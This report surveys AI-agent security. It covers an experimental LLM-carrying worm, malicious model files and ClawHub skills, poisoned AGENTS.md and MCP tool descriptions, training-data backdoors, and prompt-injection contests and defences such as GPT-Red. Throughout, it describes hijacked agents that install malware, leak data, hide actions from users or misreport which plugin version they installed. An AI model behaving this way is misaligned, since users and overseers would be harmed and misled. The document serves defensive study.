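The University of Toronto team's network was also an easy target. Every machine had a weakness and could reach all the others, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. If only one machine in ten had a weakness the worm could use, a network of 33 would contain about three targets. Guan and colleagues accept that they tested whether the worm could exploit weaknesses, not whether it could find rare ones in a well-defended network. They argue that these limits apply to their prototype rather than to the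 threat in general, because better models will write fewer faulty attacks. Better models may fix the faulty code, but they will still need a weakness to exploit.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats the experiment as stronger evidence of a worm's ability to adapt than of its ability to stay hidden. It also notes that patching, cancelling stolen credentials, isolating infected machines and dividing networks into segments would still block the worm's routes.

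### Large files and conspicuous traffic

A model's weights are far bigger than the text of AgentWorm, which fits in a chat message. The approximate size of the file is

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers can compress a model by using fewer bits per parameter, though this usually lowers its quality. Even at 4 bits per parameter, a model with 26 billion parameters takes up about 13 GB. Stanciuc reports that, according to Anthropic, a spreading model would send large files between devices that don't normally communicate, so internet providers could detect the transfers and quarantine the infected devices.

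Zhou and Freeman note that a worm could download its model's weights from a public website instead of copying them from the previous victim. This might be less conspicuous, since a TV box that streams films already downloads many gigabytes. But it would give defenders a central place to intervene, because the website could remove the file or block the downloads.

A worm on a company network can avoid many of the transfers by installing the model only on machines with GPUs, as the Toronto team's worm was built to do. Copies of the worm on other machines exchanged only questions and answers with the GPU machines. The worm still left obvious traces, such as reusing the same stolen credentials on many machines. Guan and colleagues say they deliberately did not try to hide it, and that an attacker could use the model to invent ways of avoiding detection. Nobody has tested how well that would work,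 and hiding the traffic would probably slow the worm down.

### Slow hardware

The worm on the 33-machine network took about five days to reach half the machines because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. A worm on household devices would be even slower. Stanciuc reports that each copy would probably take a day or more, and Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to take days to double.

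If the number of infected devices doubled every three days and the worm never ran short of targets, it would spread from one device to two million in about nine weeks, after about 21 doublings. Defenders would have far more time to respond than they had with WannaCry, if somebody noticed the worm early.

The infected devices would not give an attacker much computing power. A network as large as Kimwolf would have about as much as 40 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or one H100 for every 50,000 devices. Much of that power would be hard to use, because splitting a model between devices makes it slow.

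A smaller model would run faster but make more mistakes. Saxton put the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on a cheap computer that controls the lights at home. It generated about 13 tokens per second, more than 30 times as fast as the 26-billion-parameter model on 15 TV boxes. But when asked to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices, it produced the command anyway. This was an informal test with six prompts and no hacking, but it illustrates why a worm on household devices can't simply use a tiny model to run faster.

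### How much damage could a major worm do?

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) estimate the damage from worms that people write with an AI model's help to destroy or encrypt data. Such a worm need not carry a model itself. They put the cost of two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, at about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively, and think worst-case versions of these attacks could have cost around $100 billion. WannaCry, for example, contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours.

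In their view, the main obstacle for attackers is finding an "elite exploit", a way of breaking into widely used software that gives the attacker extensive control and requires no action from the user. WannaCry and NotPetya used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017.

Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters between July 2025 and January 2026. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents. The survey compared a world in which AI stopped improving with one in which it let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit within three months. Respondents assumed that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards.

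| Estimate | Effect of the more capable AI |
|---|---|
| Chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 (median response) | Roughly triples |
| Total expected damage from such worms in 2026 (median response) | Rises two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars |
| Expected yearly damage from the first major worm (risk model) | Rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion |

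The confidence intervals are wide, and Halstead and Righetti advise treating the results as rough orders of magnitude. The typical expert and typical forecaster broadly agreed on the overall size of the risk, but respondents disagreed considerably about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are. The results estimate what would happen if AI reached a certain level, not how much damage to expect in 2026.

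The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Both estimates predate Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was much better than earlier models at developing exploits. Halstead and Righetti now consider the dates conservative. They did not think the threshold had been met, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available, but they could not rule out that an open-weight model of similar ability would meet it.

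The respondents also considered whether the risk would fall if the company kept the model on its own servers with safeguards against misuse, or if it gave vetted defenders a four-month head start before releasing the weights. The median expert and forecaster thought either measure would help, but respondents disagreed about how much, and several doubted that four months would be enough.

These figures can't be applied directly to a worm that carries its own model. The Toronto team's worm needed no elite exploit, because it could use a different known weakness on each machine. Guan and colleagues argue that most real attacks already rely on known flaws and poor security practices, so a worm can be dangerous without discovering anything new. That would remove the obstacle the GovAI researchers consider most important, but the worm would spread slowly, because it has to work out each break-in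 separately, and its spread would depend on how many machines have a weakness it can use. An elite exploit, by contrast, can work on millions of similar computers within hours.

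## How does malicious code get in through models, skills and other components?

A worm has to break into each computer it infects. An attacker can avoid this by getting people to install malicious code themselves, inside something they want. Security engineers call this a supply-chain attack, because the attacker tampers with a component before it reaches its users.

AI systems have more kinds of components than most software. A developer may download a trained model, a skill, a connection to an outside tool or a set of training examples, often from a public site where anyone can post. If the office manager wanted her assistant to fill in expense forms, she would probably install a skill written by a stranger.

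### Model files that run code

Although a trained model consists mostly of numbers, loading one can run malicious code, depending on the file format. Pickle, a Python format used by the PyTorch framework, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and one of these instructions can call a function by name. An attacker can name a function that runs system commands. The commands then run with the privileges of whoever loads the file, possibly before the model has produced any output.

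The safetensors format stores only the weights, not instructions, so loading the file does not run code from it. A bug in the loading program could still be dangerous, and the weights themselves could contain a backdoor. Other formats that avoid pickle are not necessarily safe. TensorFlow's SavedModel format, for example, stores a model's computations, and researchers have used its legitimate operations to leak files and run code.

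*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) measures how common malicious models are, using a scanner called ModelShield. The scanner loads each model in a separate process, gives it made-up input, and records its requests to the operating system. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models that people had uploaded to three public sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, the most widely used site. That is about one in every 2,600 Hugging Face models scanned. All 41 used pickle or a format that can contain pickled objects.

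Ali and Case classed only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One posed as a version of the Qwen2 language model, but its main file was only 10 kB, when the weights should have been about 300 MB. Loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can run commands on the victim's computer. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners flagged it. By 19 August, ModelShield had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, including two more that were real-world malware.

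Most scanners examine a file without running it and look for functions on a list of dangerous ones. Four such scanners caught between 29% and 93% of the 41 models. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught 56%. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) attributes this weakness to the lists, which are inevitably incomplete. An attacker can use a harmful function that isn't on the list or package the file so the scanner can't open it. The fake Qwen2 model used an old PyTorch packaging format that PickleScan could not read.

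This comparison favours ModelShield because it covers only models that ModelShield had already found. In a separate check of 10,000 models, the other scanners together flagged 565, of which eight proved malicious. ModelShield caught five of the eight. On an independent set of test files, it raised no false alarms on 252 harmless models but missed 37 of 84 malicious ones. Most of those did nothing harmful when they ran; for example, some only printed text. A real attacker could also write code that waits for a particular date or input.

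Ali and Case therefore recommend using both kinds of scanner. Users can avoid much of the problem by choosing safetensors and opening other formats only in a sandbox. A stricter tool, PickleBall, allows only the functions a model's software library is known to need. It blocked all 84 malicious test files, but also 20% of the harmless ones.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

An agent follows a skill's instructions with whatever access the agent already has, so a malicious skill doesn't have to exploit a software flaw. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, nothing isolates a skill from the agent's authority, so installing one gives it complete control over the agent's identity. An expense-form skill could have the manager's assistant search her mail and send the results to a stranger.

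ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills, made this kind of attack easy because in early 2026 anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish there. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that Koi Security had audited 2,857 skills and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. The instructions for 335 of these listed a "prerequisite" that was actually Atomic Stealer, a program that steals saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Macs. Koi named the campaign ClawHavoc.

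Other counts vary widely, as *ASTELD* (2026) shows by comparing several. A wider scan found at least 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The security company Antiy attributed at least 1,184 to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). *Technical Report* (2026), from the security company Snyk, lists 76. Its researchers counted only skills they had confirmed by hand and did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged. None of these figures measures how many people installed the skills.

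The large totals also reflect a small number of attackers. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 81% came from two accounts and 86% contained fake prerequisites. This is ordinary malware with a new way of persuading a person or an agent to install it. An agent may run a program from an unknown site as one more step in its task, where a person might hesitate.

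Twelve of the 703 skills attacked the agent itself. One changed the agent's settings so that every new session downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. Another rewrote the agent's purpose and told it to spread the new instructions to other agents. Guo and colleagues do not report whether it ever succeeded, but AgentWorm's high success rate through skills suggests that this kind of attack is practical.

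### Why scanning skills is hard

Guo and colleagues tested skill scanners on 3,944 malicious skills, most of them generated for the test, and 4,000 harmless ones. Sentry's scanner, which used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to evaluate each skill, caught the most malicious skills (98.4%) but also flagged 937 of the harmless ones, or 23%. VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs, flagged only four harmless skills but caught 21.6% of the malicious ones.

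False alarms matter a great deal when most skills are harmless. In Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), *ClawHub Security Signals*, researchers from the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA describe 67,453 skills that were on ClawHub on 31 May 2026. ClawHub's automated review had labelled 206 of them malicious, about 0.3%. Suppose that figure is right and Sentry's scanner performs as it did in the test. Out of 10,000 skills, it would catch nearly all of the 30 malicious ones and also flag about

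9,970 × 0.234 ≈ 2,330 harmless skills.

A reviewer would have to check about 80 flagged skills to find each malicious one. Blocking every skill the scanner flagged would remove almost a quarter of the marketplace.

Combining scanners doesn't easily solve this. Koc and colleagues ran three on the same 67,453 skills, and only 0.69% of the skills were flagged by all three. A single scanner was responsible for 82% of the flagged skills. The scanners look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills labelled malicious, while SkillSpector, which examines a skill's instructions and the access it requests, flagged only 7% of these but 75% of the skills labelled suspicious.

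Malicious skills are hard to detect because the same instruction can be legitimate in one skill and malicious in another. A backup skill needs to read a user's files and send them elsewhere, but a spelling checker has no reason to. A scanner therefore has to determine whether the requested access fits the skill's purpose. Restricting what each skill can access would limit the damage when the scanner is wrong.

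### Tool servers and plugins that change

A component can also turn malicious after someone installs it. This is a particular concern with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. An MCP server supplies its own tool descriptions, and a malicious server can hide instructions in them, which is known as tool poisoning. Or the operator can wait until people rely on the server and then change the descriptions. Koc and colleagues also point out that a server running on the user's computer may have the user's privileges, so it can do damage even if the skill that calls it is harmless.

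Prompt injection can lead an agent to install such a server. Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper* describes an experimental AI virus that targets several coding agents. In the attack on Amp Code, the hijacked agent added a fake MCP server to its own configuration, which was actually a program that downloaded and ran the virus. The agents' developers have since patched the flaws the virus used.

Plugins have a similar problem, because whoever controls the repository that stores a plugin's code can replace it. *Plugin4Shell*, a September 2026 post by AIR, which sells a vetted marketplace, describes earlier research in which repository takeovers affected 925 skills and 134,000 agents. Marketplaces try to prevent this with version pinning, in which a reviewer approves one exact version and the marketplace records its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the code. The agent should then install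 only that version.

AIR found that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version of a plugin but did not check that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could substitute different code, and the agent would install it without the user clicking on anything and report that it had installed the approved version.

The simple remedy was to compare the code that arrives with the recorded fingerprint and stop if they differ. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires this check, since a review is useful only if the software checks that it is installing what the reviewer approved. Constantin (2026) reported in *Plugin4Shell* that Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents by 21 September, but Microsoft had not. Google did not intend to fix the Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

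### Instruction files that coding agents obey

Coding agents look for instructions in the folder where they start working. A file called AGENTS.md, for example, may explain how to test a project's code. OpenClaw keeps its startup instructions in a file of the same name, which AgentWorm exploited. With a coding agent, an attacker may not need to alter the file, because a developer who downloads a stranger's project also downloads its AGENTS.md. In December 2025, *When Your Repo Starts Talking* (Abutbul, 2025) showed that the chat assistant in Microsoft's VS Code editor added this file to every request. A malicious version could make the assistant email internal data to an outsider during ordinary coding.

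In a real attack that came to light in October 2026, the security company Forever Security stopped a customer's coding agent as it was about to install function-color, a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* traces the instruction to install it to an AGENTS.md file disguised as engineering notes. The agent had started its session in the customer's Downloads folder, which contained the file, and nobody knew how the file had got there.

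Forever Security suspects that the AGENTS.md file came from a website, because a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click and choose its name and contents. Operating systems stop downloaded programs from running without permission, but this protection does not apply to AGENTS.md because it is plain text. When the company tested the original file in an isolated virtual machine, Codex followed its instructions and ran the malicious package. The company also reproduced the attack on Claude Code.

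These experiments show that a website could have planted the file, but not whether one did. Forever Security also reports that about half of its customers have agents running in the Downloads folder. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) cautions that the company sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures.

There is also second-hand evidence that attackers have put such files in code repositories. According to Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026), the security company JFrog reported 42 repositories with malicious AGENTS.md files in late October.

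The basic remedy is to review these files as carefully as program code. *IssueTrojanBench* (2026) adds that the agent should not be able to edit them, because a malicious bug report can lead it to weaken its own rules for future sessions. Google Cloud warns that other configuration files need the same care, since they can determine which commands, tools and outside services an agent uses. Backslash Security, which demonstrated an attack that made Codex read stored credentials without asking, advises against running an agent unattended on someone else's project. Starting agents in a dedicated project folder would have avoided the October attack.

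However, reviewing a project's files may not be enough. In June 2026, Mozilla's 0DIN team made a project that contained no obviously malicious code. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* explains that routine setup steps led Claude Code to fetch hidden commands from the domain name system and run them, which opened a reverse shell. A scanner that examined only the repository would have missed those commands.

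### Attacks through software packages

Most software depends on packages that other people maintain, and attackers have long targeted the registries that distribute them. AI agents give attackers new ways to get a malicious package published or installed.

The coding agent Cline is an example of the first. Its developers used an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports. On 9 February 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that a prompt injection in a report's title could hijack this agent. The security blog JankeSec describes how an attacker could then reach the credentials for publishing Cline on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. A malicious version of Cline did appear on npm, carrying the OpenClaw agent. The users who installed it could not influence the sorting agent and might never have known it existed.

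Cline's sorting agent met all three conditions of the lethal trifecta. The most direct fix would have been to deny it access to the publishing credentials, which it didn't need for sorting bug reports.

Attackers have also targeted the coding agents on developers' computers. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) reports a worm that struck on 3 June 2026. According to Falcon Internet, the attackers hid agent configuration files in public repositories so that opening a project could start the attack and collect the developer's credentials. Stealing developers' credentials was already common by 2026, but using the victim's coding agent to start the theft was newer.

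An attacker can sometimes claim a name that an agent is likely to look for. Some websites publish a file of documentation for AI systems, called llms.txt. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported in August 2026 that researchers had found references to unclaimed names in these files on 120 domains. An attacker could register one of these names and supply malicious code under it. An agent that followed the reference could then install malware, even though the website and its documentation were genuine.

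### Poisoned training data

A model can be dangerous even if neither its file nor the software around it contains malicious code. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding training examples that pair a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, with a chosen behaviour. The backdoor is in the weights, so converting the model to safetensors does not remove it.

Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the total, so an attacker would not need to control a sizeable share of the training data. But this backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, which is simpler than making a model carry out a useful attack.

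Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed this in November with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The researchers instructed one copy of the model to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy trained on these lists never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 clean lists made for other users, the second copy answered in German on 72% of the test questions that mentioned Michael. It still answered everyone else in English.

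Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical explanation. Suppose the model learns how strongly to associate German with each of two features:

score for German = *a* × task + *b* × trigger

"Task" is 1 if the prompt asks for a list of numbers, and "trigger" is 1 if it mentions Michael. Both are 1 in every poisoned example, so they show only that *a* + *b* should be high. Training tends to attribute the high score to the task, which makes *a* high and *b* low. An ordinary question from Michael has a trigger of 1 but a task of 0, so its score is low and the model answers in English.

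The model learns which feature matters from the clean examples, which have the same task but no trigger and no link to German. To fit them, the model has to lower *a*, and it can then fit the poisoned examples only by raising *b*. As a result, any question from Michael gets a high score.

The effect also appeared without number lists carrying these hidden signals. In one test, every poisoned example showed a model cheating on simple tasks after being told that its only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when given the same instruction. When 80% of the training examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. With an ordinary instruction, the rate stayed close to the untrained model's.

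Developers who check each dataset separately could miss this. A test model trained only on the suspicious data might behave normally, and a person reading the number lists would find nothing wrong. Developers would have to test a model trained on the full mixture, and even then they might not think to try the trigger.

Clean data strengthened the backdoor most when it closely resembled the poisoned data apart from the trigger, and unrelated data did not produce the effect by itself. The attacker also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models (gave already trained models further training), so their results do not show how easily someone could plant such a backdoor in a leading commercial model.

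### What signing, scanning, pinning and inventories leave open

Companies can apply four general checks to the components they use. None covers every route.

| Check | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | Detecting changes by anyone without the publisher's signing key | Malicious publishers, stolen keys, and honest publishers who used poisoned data |
| Scanning | Finding recognisable malicious code in models, skills and packages | Harmful instructions that look legitimate, code fetched later, and backdoors in weights |
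| Version pinning | Keeping a reviewed component from changing | Components that were malicious from the start, and remote tool servers that change their behaviour |
| Component inventory | Finding every affected system after someone discovers a problem | Problems nobody has discovered, and files nobody thought to list |

A digital signature lets software confirm who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. Signing would help most against someone who takes over a plugin's repository but doesn't have the signing key. It would have done little against ClawHavoc, because the attackers published the skills themselves and could have signed them. As of 31 May 2026, ClawHub had proposed signing but not introduced it. Signatures would be more useful if ClawHub also verified publishers' identities, since it had no way to distinguish the twelve ClawHavoc accounts from those of honest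 newcomers.

Pinning blocks malicious updates, but it also delays security fixes until someone reviews the new version and changes the pin. A company using a remote MCP server can record the tool descriptions and require approval when they change, but it can't pin the server's code because that code runs on somebody else's computer.

An inventory lists a system's components and their versions. A company that learns of a malicious package can use the inventory to find the affected computers quickly, though the inventory doesn't block an attack. For AI systems, it should also include models, datasets, skills, tool servers and instruction files, which an ordinary list of software packages might leave out.

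Workloft built such a list for its own coding agents. Its scanner records the fingerprint of every instruction and configuration file and inspects any that are new or have changed. In October 2026 it covered 116 files in 43 repositories. The scanner caught all ten malicious files that Workloft had written to test it and wrongly flagged three of the company's own files. Workloft wrote both the scanner's rules and the test files, so the result is weak evidence of how well the scanner would detect unfamiliar attacks. But the list would still reveal a new AGENTS.md in one of these repositories, whatever its wording.

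## Can a model be trained to resist hijacking?

Developers can't use signatures and inventories to vet a supplier's email that the office manager's assistant reads. They try to keep text planted in such an email from hijacking the model by training it to weigh instructions by their source and by adding a separate filter to flag suspicious text.

### Ranking instructions by source

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, which ranks each text by its role label, from system at the top through developer and user to tool response. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. The manager's request for a summary therefore outranks a line in an email asking for her password reset.

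Developers train models to resist hijacking with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. In one exercise, a high-ranking message contains a PIN that the model must never reveal, and a lower-ranking message tries to extract it. In another, the model does an ordinary job, but one of its tool results contains an attack. Because a model that refused everything would be secure but useless, the model has to ignore the attack and finish the job.

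How well a model follows the ranking depends on the attacks in its training data. If the data covers only a few familiar kinds of attack, the model may learn to recognise their typical phrases instead of checking where an instruction came from.

### Attackers who adapt

A filter is usually a small, separate model trained on examples of harmless and malicious text. It checks the main model's input or output and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Developers like filters because they can add one without retraining the main model.

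*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, including filters and specially trained models. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but had generally tested them with a fixed list of old attacks or an automated search that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. In a typical attack, a program generated a text, tested it against the defence, kept the most promising versions and tried again. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

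| Defence against injection | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special symbols | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on prepared attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate model | Above 90% |
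| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate model | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Old attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time, and against the first two defences as little as 1%.

The filters failed partly because a successful attack doesn't have to look like an attack. One text that got past a filter looked like a company policy requiring anyone who rescheduled a meeting to delete a tracking file. A filter strict enough to block that text would also block real policies. The email in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot got past a classifier in much the same way.

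These tests were demanding because the attackers had plenty of computing power and, against the filters, their search program had access to the filter's confidence in each verdict. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selection of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

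### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a public contest in late 2025 to see how well leading models resisted human attackers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the UK AI Security Institute helped design it. The results appeared in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

In each of the 41 scenarios, participants wrote part of one outside source, such as the body of an email, to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, they also had to make the agent hide what had happened in its final answer. In one, a user asked for urgent emails, and participants had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they needed, but not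 which model they were attacking.

The contest drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. They hijacked every model at least occasionally, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack, and Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

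A model that resists nearly every attempt can still be hijacked in many scenarios. Participants needed about 200 attempts for each success against Claude Opus 4.5, yet they succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Those that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but those that had worked against Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, never succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a victim uses would therefore do best to practise on the most resistant one. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with small changes.

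The most successful strategy was to plant forged reasoning that the model might mistake for its own, which Ye and colleagues also found effective. But most of the models ran with reasoning switched off, so the contest provides little evidence of how well this works when a model reasons normally.

### Training an attacker and its targets together

MetaSecAlign learned from attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues point out that training gave image-recognition models real resistance only when it kept generating new attacks against them as they learned. OpenAI has since applied this idea to agents on a large scale.

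OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model trained to attack the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's browser. In one attack, the model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained the agent to resist the new attacks and released the improved version to all Atlas users.

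GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a stronger attacker that started as a copy of GPT-5.5. It trained alongside a group of defenders, repeating these steps:

1. The training software picks a task, a defender, a harmful goal and a place for the attack, such as one search result.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises the text.
3. The software inserts the final version, and the defender carries on with its task.
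4. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack obeys the rules and reaches its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and completing the user's task.
5. Training updates both models.

As the defenders learned to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red had to find another. OpenAI trained it against many defenders because an attacker trained against only one tended to settle on a narrow set of attacks. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent commercial models.

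OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers on a copy of the Gray Swan scenarios, using GPT-5.1 as the target. The company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human attackers in 13%. Part of this gap probably comes from GPT-Red's ability to test and revise its attacks on the target rather than from its training. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could also test and revise. GPT-Red did better still with the same testing tool. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never consider.

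GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent, built by Andon Labs, took messages from customers on Slack, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order something worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. The price-cutting attack used forged details to make the message seem to come from a trusted administrator. Checking the sender's identity with software outside the model should expose this kind of forgery.

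### What the training achieved

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the company's hardest test of direct injection, GPT-5.6 Sol, the version it highlighted, failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that used forged reasoning, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI also checked whether the model had simply become more reluctant to act, and reports that its ordinary abilities were unaffected.

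GPT-5.6 resisted a smaller share of attacks when they were unlike those in its training. OpenAI had trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back some datasets and the whole field of coding agents for testing. In each of these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks, but never more than 89%.

Models trained against GPT-Red may share its weak spots. It had less practice with images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks. It could change only a single tool result or a few unimportant files. AGENTS.md was off limits, on the assumption that an attacker could not reach it. AgentWorm spread by changing that file, so training against GPT-Red would not directly prepare a model for AgentWorm.

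### Figures for newer models

Developers publish safety results for a new model in a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, first published on 3 September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in tests based on GPT-Red, up from 96.23%. The earlier figure corresponds to the 3.77% attack success rate that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's attack success rate is therefore 0.21%, about one-eighteenth as high.

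OpenAI added results for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, but showed the indirect-injection scores only in a chart. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) takes Sol's score from a blog's analysis of the card and gives Luna's as 95.80%. These second-hand figures may be unreliable. Luna's score implies that 4.20% of attacks succeed, which is higher than the 2.94% that TechRepublic reports for GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI says that both new models improved substantially on their predecessors, so either the test changed or one of the figures is wrong.

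### What happens when the attacker keeps trying

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

GPT-6 Sol's score of 97.13% means that *p* is 2.87%, so the chance of at least one success exceeds 50% at the 24th attempt.

| Model | One attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Attempts needed to pass 50% |
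|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 32% | 98% | 19 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | 25% | 95% | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 2% | 19% | 330 |

An improvement from 97% to 99.8% may look small, but it makes an attacker's job more than ten times as long.

In practice, though, attempts are not independent, because an attack that fails once will often fail again on the same task, and some tasks are much easier to exploit than others. SuperAlign, an unofficial site, quotes Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts fell to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attack worked within 200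 attempts, with or without safeguards, so a single success rate for a model can be very misleading.

The formula can also understate the risk of a successful attack. It assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure, but GPT-Red and the attackers in the study by Nasr and colleagues improved their texts after every attempt.

### Why a test result is not a real-world rate

GPT-6 Sol's score does not mean that 2.87% of malicious emails would hijack an assistant running on it. GPT-Red is a much stronger attacker than most criminals, and it can practise on its target. The Gray Swan participants knew which action they had to trigger, while a real attacker might have to guess which tools an assistant has. Tests of the model alone also leave out the safeguards that a finished product adds.

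Other differences make the tests too easy. The competition allowed the attacker only one message, whereas a criminal could build trust over a week of emails. A criminal can also send the same text to thousands of people and needs only a few successes.

The success rate also depends on how attempts are counted. The competition's 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts, but participants asked for a verdict only on attempts that looked promising, and 12.8% of those succeeded. The mix of tasks affects the average too, since attacks on agents using ordinary tools succeeded almost twice as often as attacks on coding agents. The office manager can't learn from any test of a model how many malicious emails she will receive.

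The test closest to her situation involved dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra and read their users' mail. In each of 100 trials, a dot received 500 emails, including 166 attacks by a version of GPT-Red. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In a second test, the attacker refined one email at a time using the dot's responses, and all 2,638 attempts failed.

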